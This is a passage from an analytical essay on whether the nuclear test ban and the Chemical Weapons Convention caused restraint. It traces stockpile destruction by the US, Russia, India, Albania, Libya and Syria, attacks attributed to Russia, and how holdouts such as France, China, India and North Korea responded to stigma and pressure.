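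Knowing whether other states have tested matters because the remaining restraint openly depends on rivals not testing. Ulyanov said in November 2026 that Russia would have to respond if the United States or any other state tested, and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov had earlier said that Russia would resume testing only if the United States did so first. These statements fit the account in which states hold back as long as their rivals do. They fit poorly with the idea that Russia has lost interest in testing, although a government with no plans to test may also say such things to deter others.

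A moratorium could rest on the same bargain, and legally that is close to what exists now. The treaty adds a common standard of zero, sensors whose data all the signatories can consult, and the embarrassment of breaking a rule that 188 states have signed. These advantages seem modest, but they may have been enough, given that the major powers already had other reasons not to test. We can't tell from the test counts how much they mattered compared with simulation and the American lead in data.

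The dispute over Lop Nur needs short-notice inspections, which the treaty can't provide until it enters into force, so for now inspectors can only rehearse. Africanews' *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (2026) reports that nearly 250 experts with about 150 tonnes of equipment investigated an imaginary test in Namibia in November 2026, in the third full exercise in thirty years. Floyd has suggested that the United States, Russia and China ratify together, which would remove the complaint about parity that Russia gave for revoking its ratification. The three countries' presidents met in Shenzhen during the exercise and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention testing.

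## Following members after they join: the destruction of chemical weapons

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, so we can't use it to study the effects of full membership. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and inspectors have watched its members destroy their stocks. According to the OPCW (2023), inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes by 7 July 2023, when the United States, the last member with a declared stockpile, destroyed its final munition.

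That total is a poor measure of what the convention caused. Russia and the United States had declared more than nine-tenths of it, and before negotiators finished the convention, both governments had announced that they would destroy chemical weapons. Estimating the treaty's effect requires subtracting the destruction that each government had already decided on and would have carried out anyway.

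### What the United States had already decided

In *Public Law 99-145* (1985), the U.S. Congress ordered the Pentagon to destroy its entire stockpile of lethal chemical weapons by 30 September 1994. The law came more than seven years before the convention opened for signature. When the Senate debated ratification in 1997, Clinton administration officials argued, correctly as far as the old stockpile was concerned, that the convention would mostly bind others because the United States was already destroying its weapons under a law President Reagan had signed.

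But when Congress ordered the destruction in 1985, it wanted to modernise the arsenal. The old munitions were to be destroyed "in conjunction with the acquisition of binary chemical weapons", which form nerve gas only in flight and which Congress thought safer to store. If these replacements arrived late, the defence secretary could keep up to a tenth of the old stock past the deadline. Destroying old weapons while acquiring new ones to replace them shows little restraint, however many tonnes are destroyed.

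The same law also barred the army from assembling complete binary weapons before October 1987, and allowed it afterwards only if the United States had not by then entered into a verifiable agreement on such weapons. If the United States ratified a ban on possession, the treaty's date for destroying the old stock would replace the date Congress had set. When Reagan cleared the way for spending on binary weapons in July 1986, the White House called a verifiable global ban "our foremost priority" in a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1986). It also said that the country needed a small modern stockpile to deter attack until there was such a ban.

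### The weapons the United States gave up

Without a treaty, the United States would probably have had a smaller and newer chemical arsenal. Secretary of State James Baker gave a rough idea of its size in September 1989, when President George H. W. Bush offered to cut American stocks by 80 percent if the Soviet Union came down to the same level. The remaining 20 percent was roughly 5,000 or 6,000 tons. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Cut in Chemical Arms*, Baker argued that carrying out Congress's programme in full would leave the United States with stocks "vastly greater" than that.

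Baker was defending the president's plan and had reason to make the alternative look large. The binary programme was also in trouble. By July 1990 only the artillery shell was in production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output*. The Bigeye bomb had technical problems, and the rocket warhead was still in research. The United States would probably have built some weapons, but far fewer than Baker estimated.

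On 1 June 1990 Bush and the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each. The preamble to the *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1990) commits both sides to work for a global convention. The Pentagon reacted before the agreement had any legal force. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the defence secretary had dropped a request for $74.3 million for binary shells. But the Pentagon also wanted to use some of the previous year's money to keep the production lines on standby, which suggests that it was not ready to give up the weapon permanently.

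The agreement never entered into force, but the United States did not restart production. The end of the Cold War could explain this without any treaty. American planners had wanted nerve gas mainly because the Soviet army had it, and by 1990 a war with that army looked much less likely.

The effect of the negotiations is easier to see in the last 2 percent of the stockpile. Bush had wanted to keep that share, at least 500 tons, as a hedge against chemical attack while other countries eliminated their stockpiles. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Offers to Renounce Use of Chemical Arms* (1991) reports that this plan had divided the 39-nation talks in Geneva. Only the Soviet Union endorsed the plan, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *International Chemical-Arms Ban Draws Closer*.

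In *Statement on Chemical Weapons*, Bush (1991) gave up the reserve on 13 May 1991 and renounced the use of chemical weapons for any reason, including retaliation. Nixon had kept the right to retaliate with them in 1969, and during the war with Iraq a few months before the statement, Bush's officials had refused to say whether they would answer a gas attack in kind. The renunciation would take effect only when the convention entered into force, and the United States would destroy all its stocks within ten years of that date.

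Nixon had renounced biological weapons without waiting for anyone else, whereas Bush tied his promises to a treaty. Bush may have been willing to hold back only if others did, or he may have wanted something in return for weapons the United States no longer needed. The Gulf War may have changed his mind more than the delegates in Geneva did. An official told the *Los Angeles Times* that the war had given the talks "a new urgency". But the war had shown that other countries' chemical weapons were dangerous, and the United States could not get rid of those by destroying its own.

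The convention also covered weapons that the 1985 order did not cover. That order applied only to munitions in stock on 8 November 1985, and the army did not begin producing binary shells until December 1987. The convention required the United States to destroy these shells and its former production plants. The country had destroyed more than 258,000 of the shells by 1999 and finished demolishing the plants in 2006. Congress might eventually have ordered the same, since in October 1992 it stopped tying the destruction of old weapons to the purchase of binary ones, but by then negotiators had finished the convention's text.

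The convention and the talks leading to it therefore probably explain much of why the United States gave up binary weapons, and they explain why it accepted foreign inspection of its stocks, but not why it decided to destroy its old weapons.

### Deadlines that kept moving

The convention might still have made the United States destroy its old weapons sooner. The U.S. Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* (1994) and later amendments show that Congress repeatedly changed the deadline for destroying them.

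| Year of decision | Who set the deadline | Deadline for the old stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Congress | 30 September 1994 |
| 1988 | Congress | 30 April 1997 |
| 1991 | Congress | 31 July 1999 |
| 1992 | Congress | 31 December 2004 |
| 1997 | The convention, on taking effect | 29 April 2007 |
| 2006 | The convention's members, at American request | 29 April 2012 |
| 2011 | Congress | The convention's date, but no later than 31 December 2017 |
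| 2015 | Congress | No later than 31 December 2023 |

Ratification extended the army's deadline by more than two years, because the convention's deadline replaced the one Congress had set for 2004, but the army would have missed either date. The law required maximum protection for the environment and the public, and people living near the depots fought the incinerators. In 1994 Congress banned the transport of chemical weapons, so they had to stay at the nine sites where they were stored. The army had begun destroying weapons at the first of these, Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, in 1990, according to the Arms Control Association.

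The United States had destroyed only a small part of its stockpile when the convention took effect, and about 90 percent by the 2012 deadline. Most of this speed-up would probably have happened without the convention, because the army was completing facilities it had already planned. The last tenth was in Colorado and Kentucky, where local opposition had led the army to neutralise the weapons chemically instead of burning them. The delays fit the view of Chayes and Chayes that most treaty breaches come from practical and domestic difficulties, not from a decision to defy the treaty.

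The convention did make delay more awkward. Congress had moved its own deadline three times in the first seven years after setting it, but moving the convention's deadline meant asking the other members, including Iran, which Iraq had attacked with gas in the 1980s. In December 2011 the members decided, over Iran's objection, to let the United States, Russia and Libya continue past the 2012 deadline if they reported regularly on their progress, and nobody punished the three countries for the delay.

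The United States later committed to finishing by 30 September 2023, according to Israel National News, and finished twelve weeks early. Congress wanted the work done by the end of that year in any case, so pressure from other members probably mattered less than pressure at home. The treaty may have mattered more as insurance against a future Congress leaving the last and most expensive weapons in their bunkers.

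### Five other stockpiles

The table sets out the same comparison for five other members. "Joined" means ratified or acceded, and the tonnages are rounded.

| Member | Declared stock | Joined | Finished | Was destruction planned before joining? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40,000 tonnes | November 1997 | September 2017 | Yes, but it had barely begun |
| India | 1,044 tonnes | September 1996 | March 2009 | No known plan; India had denied having a stockpile |
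| South Korea | Not published | April 1997 | July 2008 | Unknown |
| Albania | 16 tonnes | May 1994 | July 2007 | No; officials found the stock after joining |
| Libya | 25 tonnes of mustard agent, plus ingredients | January 2004 | 2014 for mustard agent, 2018 for the rest | Yes, as part of a deal made just before joining |

Russia inherited the Soviet Union's promise to destroy its chemical weapons. In 1987 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union had stopped producing them and had begun work on destruction plants. In 1989, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, the chief Soviet arms negotiator said that Moscow would eliminate any amount the two sides agreed on, "even 100%". But residents of Chapayevsk, in Russia's Samara region, objected to a destruction plant near their town, according to a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' archive, and the plant never operated.

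Russia also had very little money. It missed its first deadline under the convention, which required members to destroy 1 percent of their most dangerous stocks by 2000. SIPRI describes 2002 as the first year in which all four members with declared stocks were destroying them on a large scale. The United States, Germany and other countries paid for part of the Russian work. They had reasons to help even without a treaty, because they feared that someone might steal the weapons. American aid for dismantling Soviet arms had already begun in 1991. Under the convention, however, inspectors could confirm the results for the donors, and others could hold Russia to a schedule. The convention therefore probably helped cause the destruction, even though it codified what Russia wanted to do.

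India is harder to judge. In August 1992 it issued a joint declaration with Pakistan renouncing chemical weapons, and it maintained that it had none. In June 1997, soon after the convention took effect, it declared 1,044 tonnes of mustard agent. The convention very probably caused that disclosure, because India admitted to the stock when the treaty required it to, even though doing so embarrassed it in front of Pakistan.

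It is less certain that the convention caused the destruction. The earlier denial means that India had no public plan to destroy the weapons, but it doesn't show that India wanted to keep them, since governments also hide weapons they consider useless. India was by then close to testing nuclear weapons openly, which it did in May 1998, and mustard agent added little to those. On the other hand, India could have quietly destroyed the stock before the convention took effect. It would still have had to declare the plants that made it, but it could have said that the weapons were gone. They still existed in 1997, which suggests that nobody had been in a hurry to get rid of them.

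India had signed the convention in January 1993, so its leaders, who already knew the terms, may have decided then to give up the weapons because of it. Records from the Indian cabinet or defence ministry could settle this if they showed what officials before 1993 proposed to do with the stock. Without such records, we can firmly credit the convention for India's honesty but should be more cautious about crediting it for India's disarmament.

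South Korea has never publicly confirmed its stockpile, and the OPCW refers to it only as "a State Party". South Korea gave up the weapons even though North Korea, the state it feared most, stayed outside the convention with an arsenal that South Korean officials put at thousands of tonnes. Reciprocity therefore can't explain the decision. The convention may have required South Korea to give up weapons it valued, or American protection may have made them unnecessary. Official secrecy makes it impossible to say which.

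Albania joined the convention in 1994 without declaring any chemical weapons. In late 2002 officials found canisters in a mountain bunker that the communist government had imported from China in the 1970s. Albania declared them the next year, the United States paid to destroy them, and the work finished about ten weeks late. Albania was poor and the chemicals were ageing, so it might well have accepted such an offer without a treaty. The convention explains why Albania declared the canisters and why inspectors came better than it explains why Albania wanted to get rid of them.

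Libya is the clearest case of codification at the time of joining. In December 2003, after months of secret talks with the United States and Britain, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his chemical weapons and join the convention because he wanted an end to sanctions and isolation. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities reported mustard agent and shells that he had hidden from inspectors. They continued the destruction, although they were struggling to govern the country. Foreign governments had their own reasons to help, since they did not want militias to get the weapons, but the new authorities were still carrying out an obligation that Gaddafi had accepted for the sake of a deal.

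### The attacks attributed to Russia

Russia destroyed the last of its declared weapons on 27 September 2017. Five months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from the Novichok family, developed by Soviet chemists. They survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died. In August 2020 a Novichok agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the nerve agents in both cases but did not say who had used them. Britain blames Russia for both attacks. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero statement of November 2026 adds that Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, was "highly likely" killed with another poison, epibatidine. Russia denies responsibility.

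If Britain is right, Russia had kept or made a nerve agent that it never declared. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended for hostile use, but inspectors work largely from members' declarations and from lists of named chemicals. Members did not add the Novichok agents to those lists until 2019.

The accusations from Ukraine mostly concern CS, a tear gas. Police may use it, so members do not have to destroy their supplies, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare. In May 2024 the OPCW called the allegations against Russian forces "insufficiently substantiated", according to Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*. But in November the OPCW (2024) reported that two laboratories had separately found CS in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. In a second report, the OPCW (2025) confirmed CS in grenades, soil and vegetation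 from the same region. A third report followed in June 2025.

None of these reports identified who fired the grenades. OPCW staff explained that Ukraine had asked them only to establish whether the grenades came from the front line, according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*.

On 17 November 2026 Ukraine sent the other members its own investigation of an attack on 20 September 2024. *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops* (Quell, 2026) reports that investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel, which they say shows a drone dropping a gas grenade on Ukrainian soldiers. They also traced such grenades from a Russian state factory to an arsenal and then to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. The OPCW assisted, and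 Ukraine and Britain say it confirmed that the methods met its standards. The OPCW has not itself attributed the attack to Russia. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union called for using the OPCW's procedures to identify those responsible, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*.

Ukraine counts 14,189 Russian uses of munitions with hazardous chemicals since February 2023, about ten a day, and 3,664 soldiers who sought medical help, according to UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). Outsiders have checked only a few of these cases. The United States and Britain also accuse Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, but the OPCW's reports on Ukraine have not confirmed its use.

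Russia rejects all of this. Its representative to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, called the accusations "absolutely groundless" on 24 November and said that Ukraine was using chloropicrin and tear gas itself, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. The Russian foreign ministry had earlier objected to how the evidence in the first report was gathered, according to TASS's *OPCW technical secretariat involved in Kiev’s chemical provocation against Russia* (2024). That objection has some merit, because OPCW staff did not collect the first samples, though they reviewed how Ukraine had handled them and found no break in the chain of custody.

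Most likely, Russian forces have used tear gas repeatedly and the convention has not stopped them. The gas helps them by driving soldiers out of trenches into the open, and the punishment has been light. Western governments have imposed sanctions. Russia has also failed four times in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, most recently with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. Downs and colleagues would expect this when a state gains from breaking a rule and the other parties cannot punish it enough to outweigh the gain.

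Even so, the rule has affected what Russia says publicly. The United States used tear gas openly in Vietnam and argued that it was lawful. Russian diplomats deny that Russia uses it in Ukraine, although Britain says that Russian troops have openly admitted it. No investigation has found Russia using the nerve and blister agents that made up its old stockpile. It might not have used them anyway, because that would have risked a much stronger Western response, but after 2017 it no longer had its 40,000-tonne stockpile.

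### What inspectors can and cannot constrain

The main weakness of inspecting declared stocks was obvious before the convention existed. The Los Angeles Times (1990) pointed out that inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy weapons but could not rule out a secret reserve if the original arsenal was larger than declared. The Pentagon estimated that arsenal at 75,000 tons, while Soviet officials reportedly put it at about 40,000, a difference larger than the whole American stockpile. Russia later declared about 40,000 tonnes, and inspectors saw all of it destroyed. This confirmed that Russia had kept its promise about those weapons but could not disprove the Pentagon's estimate.

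In the convention's first 25 years, no member demanded a short-notice inspection of an undeclared site. A member that accuses another needs to know where to look, and an inspection that finds nothing would help the accused. Libya's hidden shells were discovered because its government fell, and Albania's own officials found its canisters.

Inspection constrains large arsenals much better. An army that wants to fight with nerve gas needs hundreds of tonnes of it, factories to make it, plants to fill the shells and depots to store them. Members had to declare such factories and then destroy or convert them, and inspectors visit civilian plants that could take their place. A government that changed its mind would have to rebuild much of this, and inspectors, satellites or defectors might expose the work before the weapons were ready. The delay gives rivals time to respond and makes it safer for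 them to stay disarmed.

A poisoner needs only a laboratory and a very small amount of nerve agent, and an army that wants tear gas can take it from supplies that the convention allows for the police. Counting destroyed shells prevents neither. Members have begun to work on ways to help prove an attack after it happens. In October 2026 Britain supported a plan for a network of laboratories that could identify biological toxins, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. Such proof could deter a government only if it expected to face consequences.

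## Looking at states outside the treaty: stigma and pressure on holdouts

A state that belongs to a treaty may hold back because it promised to, but that can't explain why a holdout gives up the banned practice. The holdout may be responding to stigma, in which case the treaty may have helped cause the restraint. But it may also have given in to a threat or stopped needing the weapon.

Holdouts are a hard test for stigma because they tend to be the states that want the weapon most. Even if stigma fails with them, it may work on governments that care less about the weapon.

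### France and the World Court

France refused to sign the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963, and there is little sign that the treaty influenced it over the next ten years. The Nuclear Weapons Databook Project counted French tests up to 1988 and divided them into four periods.

| Period | Place | French tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1961 | Algeria | 4 in the atmosphere |
| 1961–1966 | Algeria | 13 underground |
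| 1966–1974 | French Polynesia | 44 in the atmosphere |
| 1975–1988 | French Polynesia | 111 underground |

When the treaty opened for signature, France was already testing underground, which the treaty allowed. In 1966 it moved its tests from Algeria, by then independent, to the Pacific, and resumed testing in the atmosphere. If the treaty had created a strong stigma by then, France should have been reluctant to return to atmospheric tests.

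Opposition grew in the Pacific. In 1972 Greenpeace ships sailed into the test area and delayed the tests by several weeks, according to NZHistory, a New Zealand government site. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each took France to the International Court of Justice. Australia couldn't accuse France of breaking a treaty France had never joined, so it asked the court to rule that further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific would violate "applicable rules of international law", as *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974) records.

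France replied that the court had no jurisdiction, and it sent no lawyers. It also said that the fallout reaching Australia was negligible. On 22 June 1973 the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian territory while the case continued. France held one series of tests that July and August and another between June and September 1974.

France then stopped testing in the atmosphere. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had won the presidency in May 1974 after saying he would definitely continue nuclear tests, according to The Press' *Pacific tests to go on* (1974). Less than three weeks later, his office announced that France would be able to move its tests underground after that summer's series. In December, the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to six that Australia's claim no longer had any object. According to the court's own summary, France's public statements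 had obliged it to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific.

This ruling blurs the difference between a moratorium and a treaty. France had signed nothing, but the court held that it was no longer free to change its mind. But the court had no way to enforce that obligation, and France had already ignored the court's 1973 order.

NZHistory credits "mounting international pressure" with forcing France's tests underground. The timing fits, but France could also continue its programme by testing underground, which it had learned to do in Algeria. Its first underground test in the Pacific came in June 1975, so engineers had probably begun preparing before the new president took office, though they may have begun because of the protests.

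France gave up little by moving its tests underground. Like the two superpowers, it restricted where it tested but kept testing. It had averaged about five tests a year in the Pacific atmosphere, and from 1975 to 1988 it averaged about eight a year underground. In April 1976, Giscard promised New Zealand's prime minister that all French tests would be underground but would not say when the underground tests would end, according to The Press' *Promise on tests* (1976).

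France faced similar pressure in 1995, when Jacques Chirac ended a three-year moratorium and planned up to eight underground tests. Sales of French wine plunged in Australia and New Zealand, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Fancy Price for France's Pride*. France carried out six tests, then signed the comprehensive ban on the day it opened for signature. The boycotts may have shortened the series, but they didn't prevent it. The approaching ban may even have encouraged the tests, because a government that expects to lose the right to test has a reason to finish testing first.

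### Why China signed the comprehensive ban

China also stayed outside the 1963 treaty. It held its last atmospheric test in October 1980 and announced in 1986 that it would hold no more. By then it had been testing underground for years, so, like France, it may have stopped because it no longer needed atmospheric tests rather than because of outside pressure.

China's decision to stop testing altogether in 1996 is better evidence for stigma, because a country with so little test data had no real substitute for underground tests. China tested once or twice a year while governments were negotiating the ban in Geneva, according to the EU Non-Proliferation Consortium (2018). It held its last test in July 1996. On 24 September it became the second country to sign the treaty, after the United States, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

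*Social States* (Johnston 2007) makes the best-known argument that China did this partly for its standing. Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist, studied the attitudes of Chinese diplomats who took part in security institutions between 1980 and 2000. He looked for three processes. In mimicking, newcomers copy what others do. In social influence, they seek approval and avoid disapproval without necessarily changing their views. In persuasion, they come to believe that the others are right.

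Johnston sees the test ban mainly as a case of social influence. The treaty put China at a disadvantage because it froze a large American and Russian lead in test data. Nobody had offered China a substantial reward for signing or threatened it with sanctions for refusing. Chinese officials talked about their country's image as a responsible power and the isolation it would face if it blocked a treaty that most of the world wanted. As more governments backed the ban, refusing it would have made China look worse.

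*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, an account of the talks from the Chinese side, supports part of this. It explains that China announced its halt to testing partly to convince others that it would sign on schedule, and partly to show that it was adapting to the world trend towards cooperation and arms reduction. But it also gives reasons unrelated to standing. China wanted a peaceful environment for economic growth, and it already had "an effective nuclear force for self-defense", so it gave up less by ending its tests than a country dissatisfied with its weapons would have.

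The timing also suggests that China stopped when it was ready. In October 1993 it promised to work for a treaty "no later than 1996", and it kept testing during the nearly three years this allowed. It also bargained hard, resisting on-site inspections that others might abuse and insisting that the treaty take effect only after every state able to test had joined, including its rival India. That condition has helped keep the treaty out of force, and China itself has not ratified it.

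These explanations are compatible. A satisfactory arsenal can explain why China was able to stop testing, but it could have stopped without signing anything. Concern for standing better explains why it signed, and did so on the first day. Johnston's evidence probably makes that concern look somewhat stronger than it was, because diplomats faced other countries' criticism in Geneva more than the weapons designers and generals who would lose the tests did.

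By then China had also spent two and a half years helping to write the treaty, which made it an unusual holdout. Johnston argues that this kind of contact makes governments care about one another's opinions. His mechanism would be much weaker for a government that stayed away from the talks.

### India and Pakistan test and then stop, while North Korea tests six times

India took part in the same talks but came to the opposite decision. It voted against the treaty when the UN General Assembly approved it by 158 votes to 3. In a review of the year for the Stockholm institute SIPRI, Arnett noted that India alone had declared unconditionally that it would not sign. Arnett still described the norm against testing as "universally accepted".

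In May 1998 India tested several nuclear devices on two days, and Pakistan did the same later that month. The UN Security Council condemned both countries and demanded that they stop testing. The United States imposed sanctions and Japan suspended aid. India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium and have not tested since, but neither has signed the treaty.

Stigma didn't prevent India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. It is harder to say whether stigma has kept them from testing again, because both governments announced that they had achieved what they wanted, and each knew that another test would give the other an excuse to follow. Fear of sanctions is only part of the explanation. The United States lifted most of its sanctions in 2001, when it wanted both countries' help after the September 11 attacks, and neither resumed testing.

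India had a technical reason to resume testing. In 2009 K. Santhanam, a scientist who had helped run the 1998 tests, claimed that India's hydrogen bomb had produced much less energy than announced and that the country needed more tests. The government rejected his claim and kept to its moratorium. A new test would have put India's nuclear trade at risk. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology had agreed to let India buy reactors and fuel, after India reaffirmed that it would not test.

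This bargain suggests how a treaty can affect a state that never joins it. No group of suppliers penalized the United States for its 57 underground tests in 1962, but by 1998 underground testing had become a reason to cut off aid and trade. Kimball (1999), in *The Test Ban Treaty on the Eve of the Article XIV Conference*, even called the United States, Russia and China "former nuclear testing offenders", although no treaty in force had banned underground tests outright. The end of the Cold War also helped change attitudes, and many governments objected to the South Asian tests mainly because they feared the spread of nuclear weapons. The test ban therefore deserves some credit for India's later restraint, but probably not much.

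North Korea tested nuclear devices in 2006, 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016 and again in September 2017. The Security Council responded with increasingly severe sanctions, and China, North Korea's main trading partner, voted for them. Matsick (2020), in *Shaking the Rust Off the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Ratification Process*, argues that the non-proliferation treaties and norms reinforced and legitimised this kind of pressure. If so, they raised the economic cost of testing for North Korea, but its leaders kept testing despite the sanctions.

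North Korean state television celebrated the country's nuclear tests, whereas a government that felt the stigma would more likely have hidden or excused them. Kim Jong Un announced a halt to testing in April 2018, shortly before his first meeting with President Trump. In January 2020, after the talks had failed, he said he no longer felt bound by it. North Korea has not conducted a seventh test, perhaps because six were enough or because China objects, but Kim treated the halt as something to trade, which is much more consistent with bargaining than with shame.

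### Syria joins under threat

Syria stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention for twenty years after the treaty opened for signature. It had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1968, which placed some legal limits on gas, but nothing obliged it to give up its stockpile. On 21 August 2013, during the country's civil war, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. American intelligence put the dead at more than 1,000, according to Infobae's *Siria comenzó a destruir armas químicas del régimen de Bashar al Asad* (2026). President Bashar al-Assad denied responsibility and blamed the rebels.

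President Obama had warned a year earlier that the use of chemical weapons would cross a red line, and he now threatened air strikes. The threat was serious, but the strikes were not certain, because the British parliament had refused to take part and Obama had asked a reluctant Congress for approval. Russia, Assad's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. Syria acceded to the convention on 14 September, the day American and Russian negotiators agreed on a plan.

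Syria then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* (2026). Ships carried these chemicals out of the country in 2014, and other members of the convention arranged to destroy them. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

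But Syria had not declared everything, and the attacks continued. Sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and a chlorine attack on Douma followed a year later. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) attributes the sarin attack to the government and notes that the United States responded to both attacks with air strikes. By January 2026 OPCW investigators had named those responsible in seven cases. They found that government forces had used sarin and chlorine and the Islamic State group had used mustard agent.

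In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and explain the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights and other privileges, a mild punishment for a government that was winning its war.

### What the search has found since Assad fell

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors into places they had never been able to enter. Syria had declared 26 sites. The OPCW now has information pointing to more than 100 others, and by May 2026 it had visited over 20 of them. That month its inspectors reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026) reports that Syria's envoy counted more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons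 means for Syria* reports that the rockets are the same type as those that hit Ghouta and that some of the bombs match those used in 2017.

Britain told the Security Council that the discovery disproved Assad's claim that he had no active programme after 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria*. Stored old bombs would show only that he had hidden weapons. The sarin attacks are better evidence that someone was still preparing weapons for use.

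In July 2026 the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first time since 2014 that they had verified the destruction of Syrian chemical munitions, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In early November an OPCW team identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, Asharq Al-Awsat reports, and Syria says it has handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

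As of May, inspectors had resolved only 7 of the 26 problems they had found in Syria's original declaration, and the other 19 could involve large quantities of undeclared agents. Syria is also investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo. Its UN ambassador complains that Israeli attacks have at times stopped the search.

### What the convention added to the threat

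Assad joined the convention because he feared air strikes, and perhaps because Russia insisted. The convention alone had not been enough to make Syria join in the previous twenty years. But the threat alone probably could not have removed the stockpile. Obama's planned strikes were meant to punish and deter, and bombing stores of nerve agent could have released it over the people nearby. Assad might have responded to the threat by simply promising not to use gas again, while keeping all of it.

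The convention gave the negotiators a more precise demand because it already defined what Syria had to declare. The OPCW also already employed inspectors who had watched other countries destroy their weapons. Writing new rules and hiring new inspectors would have taken months, while the threat was losing force. Joining a treaty that almost every other country had joined was probably also less humiliating for Assad than surrendering weapons to Washington, and easier for Russia to support.

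Stigma may help explain why the United States threatened to bomb Syria's government in 2013. By July of that year, the United Nations estimated that the country's civil war had killed more than 100,000 people, most of them with ordinary weapons, and the United States had not threatened to bomb the government over those deaths. It did so after roughly 1,000 people died from gas. American officials also worried that terrorists might obtain the chemical weapons, and Obama had staked his credibility on his warning that using them would cross a red line. But he chose chemical weapons for that warning because he expected other governments to see them as different from ordinary weapons.

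It is less clear how much the convention restrained Assad afterwards. He could still order chlorine attacks, because chlorine has many civilian uses and is easy to buy. The later sarin attacks show that he kept enough nerve agent or ingredients for at least a few bombs. Still, none of the attacks after Ghouta killed as many people, and an army with the full 1,300 tonnes could have done much more harm. Fear of further American strikes may partly explain the lower death tolls, though the strike of April 2017 did not prevent the attack on Douma.

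The OPCW notes that Syria's obligations under the convention remain valid regardless of any change in government, so when Assad fell, the new authorities inherited a duty to find and destroy his weapons, a procedure for doing it, and a list of questions that inspectors had been asking since 2014. They had their own reasons to cooperate, since they wanted good relations with the West and the weapons had killed Syrians. Without the convention, they would probably still have wanted to get rid of the weapons, but they would have found it harder to prove that they had done so.

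### The four states still outside

Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the Chemical Weapons Convention for such different reasons that membership is a poor guide to which states want chemical weapons.

South Sudan has no known chemical weapons. It became independent in 2011 and soon fell into civil war. In 2017, OPCW's *South Sudan to Join Chemical Weapons Convention* quoted South Sudan's representative as saying it had "no reason to sit on the fence". In November 2023 it promised in a joint communiqué with the OPCW (2023) to finish joining as soon as possible, but three years later it still had not joined. The most likely explanation is that a poor and unstable government has had more urgent things to do.

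Israel, the only one of the four to have signed the treaty, sent six observers to the OPCW members' conference in 2024, and its ambassador addressed the meeting, according to the OPCW (2025). Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s and has not openly used it since. It refuses to join as long as Israel stays outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither country admits to having chemical weapons. Their silence may be a sign of stigma, but it also helps keep rivals uncertain about what weapons they have.

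North Korea, the most revealing of the four, boasts of its nuclear weapons but denies having the chemical arsenal that South Korea attributes to it. In February 2017 two women killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport by smearing the nerve agent VX on his face. The United States blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. We would expect this difference in openness if the stigma against chemical weapons were stronger than the stigma against nuclear ones. A simpler explanation is that a nuclear arsenal deters enemies only if they know about it, while a government that orders an assassination has reason to hide its role.

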